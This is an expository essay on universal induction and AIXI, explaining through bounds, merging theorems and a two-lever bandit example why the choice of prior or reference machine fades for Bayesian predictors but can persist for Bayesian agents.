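# Why the prior stops mattering for Bayesian predictors but can keep mattering for Bayesian agents

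## What do Bayesian predictors and Bayesian agents do, and where does the reference machine come in?

Bayesian learning uses probabilities to draw conclusions from evidence. A learner starts with a set of hypotheses, assigns each one a probability before seeing any data, and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as data arrive. The starting probabilities are the learner's prior. The rule doesn't determine the prior, so two learners can start with very different priors without either having reasoned badly.

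The usual defence of the Bayesian method is that the prior, meaning the learner's initial beliefs, matters less and less as data accumulate, until it has almost no effect. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), an introduction for non-specialists, gives this defence. Theorems support it for a predictor, which watches a stream of data and forecasts what comes next. An agent also acts, and its actions help determine which data it gets. Two agents with different priors may therefore act differently, see different data, and go on disagreeing. The theory of universal artificial intelligence studies ideal learners with unlimited computing power, and one of its central questions is how much of the defence still holds for agents.

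### Prior, posterior and mixture

A hypothesis in this setting is a complete rule for the data. Given everything observed so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation. Let ν stand for a hypothesis, w(ν) for its prior probability (also called its weight), and ν(x) for the probability that ν gives to a sequence of data x. This last quantity is the likelihood. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis in the light of the data:

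w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x), where ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν.

The denominator ξ is the mixture, the average of what all the hypotheses predict, with the prior as weights.

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased so that it lands heads 90% of the time, and the learner gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, the posterior for the biased coin is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. The mixture's forecast probability of heads rises from 0.70 to about 0.76.

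The learner in this example forecasts with the mixture throughout and never decides which coin it has. Rathmanner and Hutter stress that good prediction does not require identifying the correct hypothesis.

One property of the mixture matters more than its simplicity would suggest. Let μ be the true hypothesis. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and w(μ) · μ(x) is one of them,

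ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every finite x.

The mixture ξ dominates the true hypothesis μ, which means that ξ gives the actual data at least w(μ) times the probability μ gives them, however badly the other hypotheses do. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of μ. The proofs that predictors converge start from this inequality, which is useful only if w(μ) is above zero. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays there, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

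### Programs as hypotheses

Two hypotheses are enough for a coin, but a learner meant to handle any regularity needs far more, along with a rule for dividing the prior among them. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, provided both in 1964 by treating hypotheses as computer programs.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that consists of a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it, much as one laptop can run any program. We fix one universal machine U and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A row of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a thousand random digits have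 high complexity because a program can hardly do better than spell them out. Similarly, the complexity K(ν) of a hypothesis ν is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities ν assigns.

Solomonoff's approach then yields the weights

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability. The weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another. Rathmanner and Hutter present this prior as a compromise between two old maxims. It gives every hypothesis in the class a positive weight, in line with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts, and it gives simpler hypotheses more weight, in line with William of Occam's preference for simple theories.

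A mixture is universal if it gives positive weight to every hypothesis in this class. The class is slightly wider than "everything computable". It contains every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approach from below, even if the program gives no bound on the remaining error (such hypotheses are called lower semicomputable), and it allows the probabilities of the possible continuations to sum to less than 1. The class is widened so that it includes ξ itself, which a program can approach from below but cannot compute exactly.

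Another way to get a universal mixture from U is to feed it random bits, one coin toss per bit, and assign each string x the probability that the output begins with x. A program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs again count for more. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that random programs and weighted sums produce exactly the same family of priors. Every working program for U consists of a code word that names some simpler machine, followed by a program for that machine, and the length of the code word fixes the weight of the corresponding hypothesis. Conversely, for any positive weights that sum to at most 1 and that a program can approach from below, there is a universal machine whose code words have the lengths to match. Choosing a reference machine is therefore the same as choosing prior weights.

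### How much the choice of machine can change

Suppose one person measures complexity on machine U and another on machine V. Anyone who has a program for U can run it on V by putting an interpreter in front of it, that is, a program for V that imitates U. If the interpreter is c bits long, then

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c for every x,

and the same holds in the other direction with the length of the opposite interpreter. This is the invariance theorem. The constant depends on the two machines and not on x, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, and it changes any hypothesis's weight by at most a fixed factor, 2 to the power of that number. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, spell out the consequence for prediction. When a universal predictor forecasts a computable sequence of zeros and ones, a multiple of the sequence's complexity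 bounds the number of its wrong guesses, and so a new machine moves that bound only by a constant.

The constant can still be large. An interpreter of 100 bits is tiny as software goes, yet it allows a weight to differ between two machines by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. And for any string, however complicated, someone can design a universal machine on which its complexity is one bit. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance and assume that the reference machine is "natural", meaning roughly that short interpreters connect it with other sensible machines. They concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural, and that defining it by reference to the most natural machine would be circular. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument from a fixed-size interpreter but allow that the choice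 of machine may have practical effects.

The choice of reference machine doesn't seem to matter much for a predictor. It keeps receiving data whichever machine it uses, and enough data can overcome a fixed handicap from that choice.

### Environments, policies and rewards

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that selects the next action from the history, possibly at random. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the action just taken. The hypotheses ν are now environments, and μ is the true one. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) covers environments that may not show the agent everything relevant, may never return to an earlier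 state, and may contain traps, which are regions the agent cannot leave.

A Bayesian agent updates as a predictor does, but its history includes its own actions as well as percepts. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. The policy's probabilities are the same under every hypothesis about the environment, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. The agent therefore learns about the environment only from the percepts, though its actions affect how informative those percepts can be.

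The agent wants reward over the long run, and an endless sum of rewards may be infinite. The common remedy is geometric discounting: a reward loses value with each step of delay, by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after history h is the expected discounted reward from that point on,

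V(π, ν, h) = expected value of (1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, so that values for patient and impatient agents sit on the same scale.

Discounting in effect limits how far ahead the agent looks. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the effective horizon for a tolerance η as the smallest number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry at most a share η of the total weight. At a tolerance of 5%, the horizon is 29 steps for a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 299 steps for γ = 0.99. An agent will give up reward now for information only if that information increases its reward within roughly that span, which is why arguments about experimentation often involve the agent's patience.

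### AIXI

If the agent knew the true environment μ, it could calculate the best action, though the calculation would usually be very long. It would consider each action, each percept that might follow, each action it might take then, and so on, and work back from the end of this tree to the best first action. The Bellman equations express this backward reasoning. For the case where μ is unknown, Marcus Hutter proposes keeping the equations but replacing μ with the universal mixture ξ (*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter 2003). The resulting agent is AIXI.

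Write Q(h, a) for the value of taking action a after history h and acting as well as possible from then on, as judged by ξ. Then

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · max Q(hae, a′)],

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e, r is the reward contained in e, hae is the history extended by the action a and the percept e, and the maximum is over the next action a′. After history h, AIXI takes the action a for which Q(h, a) is greatest. In words: AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, where the expectation averages over all the environments in the class according to their posterior weights, and where AIXI assumes that it will go on choosing in the same way.

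Each imagined percept lengthens the history, so forecasts further down the tree use the posterior AIXI would hold after that percept. The calculated value of an action therefore already includes the benefit of any useful information it might reveal. AIXI explores when it expects to gain more reward from knowing more than it gives up by exploring, and it has no separate drive to explore. As Genewein and colleagues note, it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

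AIXI is an ideal that no program can compute, although approximations exist. It is also a family of agents. When two actions tie for the greatest Q, the definition permits either. Much more importantly, each reference machine gives a different ξ and therefore a different AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges both points. By definition, each agent in the family does best on average over environments if the average uses that agent's own weights. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem like the one for K can make the differences between these agents harmless.

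The reason lies in the two roles ξ plays in the formula for Q. It supplies the forecast of what would follow from each action, and because the agent chooses its action by comparing these forecasts, it also determines which of them will be tested against data. A predictor's prior affects only its forecasts, so changing the prior leaves the observed sequence the same. For an agent, a different prior may change the forecasts enough to alter the action. The two versions of the agent then have different histories, and results about learners who see the same data no longer apply to them directly.

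### Two levers

A small numerical example illustrates both roles. A learner faces two levers, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The learner knows that the left lever gives 1 with probability 0.5, but does not know the right lever's fixed probability, p. The true value of p is 0.7, so the right lever is better. Such problems are called bandits, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", and they are the simplest environments in which exploring can conflict with using current knowledge to collect reward.

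The hypotheses are the possible values of p, from 0 to 1, so the prior is a density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that p lies there. Beta priors are convenient because they are simple to update. The density of Beta(α, β) is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). Its mean, α / (α + β), is the learner's probability that the next pull of the right lever pays. Each pull of the right lever adds 1 to α if it pays and 1 to β if it does not. Pulls of the left lever change neither number, because every hypothesis about p gives the left lever's results the same probability.

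Two learners will face these levers. The open-minded learner has the prior Beta(1,1), which is flat, so every value of p is equally plausible and the mean is 0.5. The pessimist has the prior Beta(1,9), which puts most of its weight on low values and has a mean of 0.1. The open-minded learner would hold the same opinion after watching the right lever fail eight times in a row. The pessimist is mistaken about the lever but open to correction, since its prior density is above zero at and around 0.7.

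Both learners can serve as predictors, watching somebody else repeatedly pull the right lever, or as agents, each choosing which of its own two levers to pull.

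## Why do predictors with different priors come to agree?

As predictors, the two learners each state the probability that the right lever will pay on the next pull, and then both see the result. After s successes in n pulls, the open-minded learner's forecast is (1 + s)/(2 + n) and the pessimist's is (1 + s)/(10 + n). If the lever pays exactly 70% of the time, their forecasts are as follows.

| Successes so far | Open-minded learner | Pessimist | Gap |
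|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.051 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.006 |

For large n, the gap between the two forecasts is about 5.6/n. It shrinks because the eight extra failures in the pessimist's prior matter less as real pulls accumulate. The effect of chance shrinks more slowly, since the share of successes in n pulls typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.46/√n. After roughly 150 pulls, chance typically shifts either forecast by more than the gap between them.

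A lever is easy to learn about because one number describes it and no pull affects the next. The general theorem also covers harder cases, where each outcome can depend on the whole past and the hypotheses can include every computable rule.

### How dominance limits the total error

A predictor can guess each symbol in a deterministic sequence of zeros and ones, such as the output of a program, by always choosing the one that the mixture ξ makes more probable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short argument that this predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Whenever it guesses wrong, ξ gave the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability ξ gives to the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and, by dominance, never falls below w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If w = 2^(−K), the probability can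 halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes. For example, it makes at most 100 mistakes on a sequence that takes 100 bits to program, however long the sequence runs.

When the truth μ is itself random, even someone who knows μ guesses wrong some of the time, so counting mistakes is no longer a fair test. The better measure is the distance between the forecast and the true probability. Let "past" stand for everything observed before step t. The relative entropy at step t is

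d_t = Σ μ(a | past) · ln [ μ(a | past) / ξ(a | past) ], summed over the possible next symbols a.

This is the average, under the true distribution, of the log of the true probability minus the log of the forecast probability. It is zero if the two probabilities are equal for every symbol and positive otherwise.

Now add up d_t over the first n steps and take the expected value under μ. Call the result D_n. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of all the one-step probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence. The sum therefore collapses into a single term:

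D_n = expected value of ln [ μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ].

Dominance says exactly how large the ratio inside the logarithm can get. Since ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every x, the ratio never exceeds 1/w(μ), and so

D_n ≤ ln (1/w(μ)) for every n.

The last step goes from relative entropy to ordinary squared error. At any single step, the sum over symbols of (μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past))² is at most d_t. For two symbols this is a standard inequality. Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, proves it for any finite number of symbols by lumping them into two groups, those that ξ overrates and those that it underrates. Putting the pieces together,

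total expected squared error over n steps ≤ D_n ≤ ln (1/w(μ)).

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the total stays finite as n grows. Infinitely many nonnegative terms can have a finite total only if they shrink to zero. The mixture's forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

A universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The derivation still holds if we treat the missing probability as the probability of an extra symbol that never occurs.

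Ray Solomonoff proved this result in 1978 for the universal mixture and binary sequences. Hutter extended it to any finite alphabet and to any countable class of hypotheses with positive weights. With the universal mixture's weights, the bound becomes K ln 2, or about 0.69 K.

With K = 100, the bound is 69.3. In a binary sequence, the errors in the probabilities of a one and a zero are equal in size, so the squared errors in the probability of a one add up to at most half the bound, or 34.7. Each forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 3,500, even in an endless sequence.

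The allowance depends on the logarithm of the prior weight on the truth, so a prior that gives the truth a thousand times less weight adds only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the allowance. A learner can therefore start out badly wrong about which hypotheses are plausible and still make little extra prediction error.

A bound on an expected value still allows a small chance of a very large total error, but *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) also bounds that chance. It uses a slightly different distance, the squared difference between the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that the total of this distance exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is less than one in 20,000 for c = 20.

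The bound limits the total error, but not when errors occur. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes convergence as both fast and slow. On a computable sequence, the universal predictor makes few wrong guesses, but its probability for the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function would. This is roughly because "continue the pattern, but break it at step one million" is also a short program, so the predictor must reserve a little probability for a break at every step that is easy to describe.

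### From good forecasts to good guesses

Close forecasts do not automatically produce the same guesses. If the true probability of a one is 0.501 and the forecast is 0.499, the two are nearly identical and the best guesses are opposite. Hutter deals with this by bounding the errors directly. Let E be the number of wrong guesses expected, over some stretch of data, from a predictor that knows μ. The mixture predictor's expected number exceeds E by at most

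2D + 2√(E · D), where D ≤ ln (1/w(μ)).

With K = 100, if the informed predictor makes 1,000 errors, the mixture may make up to 665 more. If the informed predictor makes a million errors, the mixture may make up to 16,790 more, an increase of less than 2%. The excess can keep growing, but the ratio of the two error counts tends to 1.

The square-root term comes from probabilities close to one half. Suppose one symbol has true probability 1/2 + d and the mixture predictor guesses the other. Its forecast must be off by at least d, which uses up at least 2d² of the allowance, while the bad guess adds only 2d to the expected number of errors. Each unit of allowance therefore allows at most 1/d extra expected errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of argument to show that if the true probabilities always stay at least ε away from one half, the expected number of extra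 errors over all time is at most D/ε. For probabilities as far from one half as the right lever's 0.7, and K = 100, that is about 347.

Forecasts can also guide decisions. Hutter's 2007 paper covers any decision that carries a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, where the loss depends on the decision and the next symbol. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who knows μ and always decides accordingly. Someone who decides by the mixture has a total expected loss whose square root exceeds √L by at most √(2 ln(1/w)). Choosing whether to carry an umbrella is one such decision. It affects whether the forecaster gets wet but not the weather, so the data are the same either way.

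### Two reference machines, one sequence

So far the theorem brings a single forecaster to the truth. Agreement between two forecasters follows in one more step. Let ξ_U and ξ_V be the universal mixtures built on machines U and V, and let K_U and K_V be the complexity of the truth μ on each. For any three numbers, the square of u − v is at most twice the square of u − m plus twice the square of v − m. Apply this with u and v as the two forecasts and m as the true probability, then add up over symbols and steps:

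total expected squared difference between the forecasters ≤ 2 (K_U + K_V) ln 2.

The total is finite, so the difference between the forecasts tends to zero with probability one.

If K_U = 100 and K_V = 300, the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−100) on one machine and 2^(−300) on the other, which differ by a factor of about 10^60. The first forecaster's total squared error is at most 69.3 and the second's is at most 207.9, so the total squared difference between their forecasts is at most 2 × 400 × 0.693, or about 555. In a binary sequence, this means that on average at most about 28,000 of their forecasts differ by more than 0.1.

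Whether a bound of 28,000 is large depends on the amount of data. It is useless to someone with a hundred observations, and Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes such bounds arbitrarily large. But these bounds are upper limits, so actual predictors may agree much sooner.

A related result does not assume that some hypothesis in the class generates the data. A predictor's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that on any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most ln(1/w), where w is that predictor's weight. Each universal mixture is a member of the class that the other averages over, so neither ξ_U nor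 ξ_V can have a total log loss more than a fixed amount above the other's. That amount depends on the length of an interpreter between the two machines.

### What the levers cost their two observers

The derivation needs a positive weight on the truth, and the two learners at the levers don't have one. Their priors are densities, and a density gives any single value of p, including 0.7, a probability of zero. Hutter repairs the argument by using a small interval around the true value instead. After n pulls the data can pin p down only to within about 1/√n, so values in an interval of that width still predict the data about as well as the truth does. The weight of the interval shrinks like 1/√n, and the bound therefore creeps up with the logarithm of n. For one unknown probability it is approximately

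D_n ≤ ln (1/w(p)) + ½ ln (n/2π) + ½ ln (1/(p(1 − p))),

where w(p) is now the height of the prior density at the true value.

At p = 0.7, the open-minded learner's prior density is 1 and the pessimist's is about 0.0006. After 1,000 pulls the bounds are 3.3 and 10.7, and after a million they are 6.8 and 14.2. Both keep rising very slowly, but the difference between them stays at 7.4 because the prior enters the formula only through the first term, which does not depend on n.

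The two learners approach each other faster than either approaches the right answer. Each learner's squared error shrinks roughly like 0.21/n, so the sum of its squared errors grows without limit. The squared gap between the learners shrinks like 31/n², which has a finite sum.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

All of this concerns predictions of the next symbol. Forecasters may also hold opinions about the distant future, such as whether the lever's long-run success rate will exceed 0.65, or whether every raven anyone ever sees will be black. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that these opinions converge too. In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2018) traces the idea that shared evidence brings forecasters together at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and credits Blackwell and Dubins with what appears to be the first general theorem.

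Their theorem compares two forecasters by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the distance is 0.02, the forecasters' probabilities for any future event, however contrived, differ by at most two percentage points.

The theorem requires absolute continuity, meaning that every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. If this holds, then with probability one under μ, the total variation distance between μ's and ξ's forecasts of the entire future tends to zero as data accumulate. The theorem does not require μ to be the true distribution or ξ to be a mixture. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) states it for two people with different priors who agree on which events have probability zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds that when absolute continuity holds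 in both directions, each person is certain in advance that their forecasts will merge.

In the lever example, this demands much more than agreement about the next pull. After 700 successes in 1,000 pulls, the learners' forecasts for pull 1,001 differ by only 0.006. But the open-minded learner's probability that the long-run success rate exceeds 0.697 is about 0.57, while the pessimist's is about 0.42. A small difference in where each thinks p lies has little effect on the forecast for a single pull, but it matters a good deal when the question depends on the exact value of p. This larger disagreement also disappears, but more slowly. After 70,000 successes in 100,000 pulls, the learners' probabilities for any event differ by at most about 0.015.

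The proof follows the likelihood ratio in favour of the truth,

Z_t = μ(x₁…x_t) / ξ(x₁…x_t).

It first shows that Z_t converges to a finite limit. Suppose ξ generates the data. The next symbol a then comes with probability ξ(a | past) and multiplies the ratio by μ(a | past)/ξ(a | past). Averaged over the possible symbols, this multiplier is 1, so the expected next value of the ratio equals its present value. A process with this property, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, is called a martingale. By a classical theorem, a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. So under ξ, the event that Z_t fails to converge has probability zero. By absolute continuity, any event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ, so Z_t converges with probability one under μ too.

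The limit, Z, must also be positive with probability one under μ. Under absolute continuity, Z acts as a density, so the probability of any event under μ equals the average of Z under ξ, counting Z as zero outside the event. For the event that Z is zero, this average is zero, so the event has probability zero under μ.

If Z_t approaches a number Z that is neither zero nor infinite, then for large t the ratio Z_(t+k)/Z_t is close to 1, no matter how large k is. That ratio is the conditional probability that μ assigns to the k symbols that came next, divided by the one that ξ assigns them. So μ and ξ come to assign nearly the same probability to whatever sequence comes next. For any event A, their forecasts differ by at most the average of |Z/Z_t − 1| under ξ, given the past. This bound is the same for every event, and a further limit theorem shows that it goes to zero.

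### Comparing the two theorems

Both theorems depend on the ratio Z_t. Dominance keeps Z_t at or below 1/w for every possible sequence and at every step, and the logarithm of 1/w bounds the total error. Absolute continuity requires only that Z_t end up finite on the sequences that μ actually produces. Because it sets no bound on Z_t in advance, it gives no bound on the total error.

In the lever example, absolute continuity holds in both directions but dominance holds in only one. The pessimist's density is never more than nine times the open-minded learner's, so the open-minded mixture dominates the pessimist's with a fraction of 1/9. The pessimist's mixture doesn't dominate the open-minded one with any fraction, because the ratio between their probabilities for a run of successes grows without limit as the run gets longer. For ten successes in a row, the open-minded learner's probability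 is 1/11 and the pessimist's is 1/92,378. Absolute continuity holds in both directions because the two learners agree on which events have probability zero. For example, both give probability zero to a run of successes that never ends.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem has the stronger conclusion, since it covers all events, including those that no finite amount of data could settle, but it doesn't show how quickly the predictors come to agree. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* derives a bound on errors from absolute continuity alone. With probability one, the square root of the mixture predictor's error count exceeds the square root of the informed predictor's error count by at most a constant times √(ln ln t). The double logarithm hardly matters, as ln ln of a billion is only about 3. The bound's weakness is the constant, which is finite but depends on the sequence and can't be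 calculated beforehand.

Both theorems apply to a universal mixture, because dominance implies absolute continuity. For every computable truth μ, the universal predictor has a finite bound on its total error, and its forecasts about the entire future merge with those of μ. This holds on any reference machine, even a very bad one. Two universal predictors on different machines also merge with each other, since each merges with μ.

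### Agreement without a true hypothesis

Both theorems measure forecasters against a true μ. Vovk derives a form of agreement that refers to neither a true μ nor a prior, by having imaginary sceptics bet against the forecasters. Two forecasters announce probabilities for the same next outcome. Each faces a sceptic who starts with a capital of 1, bets at that forecaster's odds and may never risk going bankrupt. If a forecaster's probabilities are good, their sceptic should not get rich.

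Each sceptic can bet more heavily on outcomes that the rival forecaster rates higher, in proportion to the square root of the ratio of the two probabilities. The overlap between the forecasts, A, is the sum over outcomes of √(p·q), where p and q are the two forecasters' probabilities. It is 1 when the forecasts are identical and smaller otherwise. One sceptic may win and the other lose, but every outcome multiplies the product of their capitals by 1/A².

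After 7 successes in 10 pulls, the learners' forecasts are 0.667 and 0.400 and the overlap is 0.964. The product of the sceptics' capitals therefore grows by 7.7% on the next pull, whether or not the lever pays. If forecasters kept disagreeing this much, at least one sceptic's capital would grow without limit, and at least one forecaster would be discredited. If neither sceptic's capital ever exceeds 1,000, the product never exceeds a million, so a disagreement this large can happen at most 186 times.

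## When do even predictors fail to agree?

The agreement theorems assume that no forecaster has ruled out what actually happens. A forecaster who has ruled it out can see the same data as the others forever and never agree with them. For example, suppose the right lever pays 70% of the time. A dogmatist who is certain that it pays half the time will always forecast 0.5, while the open-minded learner's forecast approaches 0.7.

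A forecaster can fail without looking as stubborn as the dogmatist. Suppose her prior is flat between 0 and 0.6, and zero above that. She updates on every pull exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but if the true rate is above 0.6, her posterior concentrates just below 0.6 and her forecast never rises past it.

### Why absolute continuity is close to necessary

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni prove in *Merging and Testing Opinions* (2014) that absolute continuity is "(essentially) necessary" for two forecasters' opinions about the whole future to merge. Suppose an event has probability zero under a forecaster P and probability 0.3 under the truth Q. P's probability for the event stays at zero after any history. Q's probability for it changes with the data, but its average under Q is 0.3 at every step, so the gap between the two also averages 0.3 at every step. The result is only "essentially"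 necessary because the proof assumes that P gives every finite history a positive probability. After a history of probability zero, Bayes' rule does not determine what P should believe.

Forecasts of the next symbol can converge under weaker conditions than forecasts of the whole future, as with the open-minded learner. Its prior is a density, so it assigns probability zero to the right lever's long-run success rate being exactly 0.7, which has probability one under the truth. The learner therefore never merges with the truth about the whole future, although its forecast for the next pull tends to 0.7.

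A theorem that Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev proved in 1977 shows exactly when absolute continuity holds. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, state it for binary sequences and forecasters who give every finite history a positive probability. Absolute continuity holds exactly when the distances between next-symbol forecasts have a finite total with probability one under the truth. The distance is the same one as in Hutter's 2007 bound, based on the square roots of the probabilities. For the levers, it is roughly proportional to the squared difference between the forecasts. The open-minded learner's squared errors have an infinite total, so it does not merge with the truth. The squared differences between its forecasts and the pessimist's have a finite total, so the two learners merge with each other.

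*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a paper on learning in games, argues that people's beliefs rarely meet the condition and typically fail to merge even about the next step. It concludes that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs.

### Opinions that agree on every finite history

Absolute continuity is also not always enough. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes countable additivity, which means that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, a standard foundation for subjective probability, guarantee this only for finite lists.

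Pomatto and colleagues use this difference to construct a forecaster who gives probability ½ to a coin that stays fair forever and ½ to a coin that is fair up to some unknown toss and then produces only zeros. He is sure that the second coin changes at some toss, but he gives each particular toss probability zero. However long he waits, he remains sure that the change, if there is one, lies ahead. Every finite history therefore has the same probability under both coins, and his weights never move from ½. If the coin really is fair forever, someone who knows this is certain that ones will keep appearing, while the forecaster always gives that event probability ½. A countably additive forecaster would have to spread the probability of a change over particular tosses, so less and less of it would remain ahead.

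Pomatto and colleagues characterise the opinions that avoid this failure. An opinion P merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it if and only if P is not a mixture of two different opinions that both agree with P on every finite history. Such a mixture merges with neither component, because the data support both equally. Otherwise, events that finite data can settle approximate every other event arbitrarily closely, so agreement about those events extends to all events. No countably additive opinion is such a mixture, so the ordinary priors in the lever example avoid the failure.

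### Random sequences on which a universal predictor fails

Convergence with probability one still allows exceptions. For example, a fair coin could land heads every time, although this has probability zero. Given this sequence, a universal predictor would become nearly certain that the next toss will be heads, while the true probability stayed at 0.5. This exception is harmless because the data look nothing like tosses of a fair coin, but other exceptions may not be.

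Per Martin-Löf gave a precise meaning to "looks random". A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out, such as checking that it obeys the law of large numbers. Equivalently, if ξ is a universal mixture, the ratio ξ(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ) stays below some constant along the sequence. The set of random sequences has probability one under μ, so one might expect universal predictors to converge on all of them.

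Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, proved that some universal predictors do not converge to the true probabilities on some random sequences. In their proof, the true distribution μ is a fair coin. Starting from any universal mixture M, they build a sequence α digit by digit. The nth digit is 0 if M then assigns the first n digits a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M therefore never assigns the first n digits a higher probability than the fair coin does, so α is random.

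Next they construct a hypothesis ν that spreads its probability evenly over the sequences that come before α in dictionary order. Wherever α has a 0, a 1 there would produce a sequence that comes after α, so ν assigns the 0 probability 1. A program can approach ν from below because it can approach α from below in dictionary order. Finally they mix ν and M, with weights 8/9 and 1/9. The new mixture is still universal, since it gives every hypothesis at least a ninth of the weight that M gave it. But at the places where α has a 0 followed by a 1, which never become rare, the new mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2.

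This contrived failure occurs on a sequence that a fair coin has no chance of producing. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal mixture fails on some random sequence, and Huttegger and colleagues report that nobody has yet identified exactly which sequences Solomonoff's predictor converges on. Hutter and Muchnik also built a different predictor that does converge on every random sequence, but it does not dominate every hypothesis. The method in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020) forecasts with the single computable hypothesis that best explains the data so far, and its total squared error is finite on every random sequence.

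Two forecasters count as compatible here if the total relative entropy between their next-symbol forecasts has a bounded expected value, as in Solomonoff's theorem. Huttegger and colleagues prove that if a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable forecaster, that forecaster's next-symbol forecasts merge along the sequence with those of every compatible computable forecaster. If the sequence is not random for that forecaster, merging fails with at least one of them. The theorem does not cover universal mixtures, because they are not computable.

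### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff's method object that its prior depends on the reference machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders answer the first objection by pointing to convergence and the second by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these answers undercut each other, because computable approximations need not converge.

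The argument rests on a construction that Hilary Putnam used in 1963. Given any computable predictor ρ, let x be the sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which ρ gives the lower probability. Since ρ is computable, so is x. But ρ gives each symbol of x a probability of at most ½ (or slightly more, if the program has to round), so it gives the first n symbols a probability of about 2^(−n) at most, and the whole sequence a probability of zero. A universal mixture gives x a positive weight and learns to predict it. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) proves a recent version of the result, that no computable predictor can compete with all other computable predictors on every sequence.

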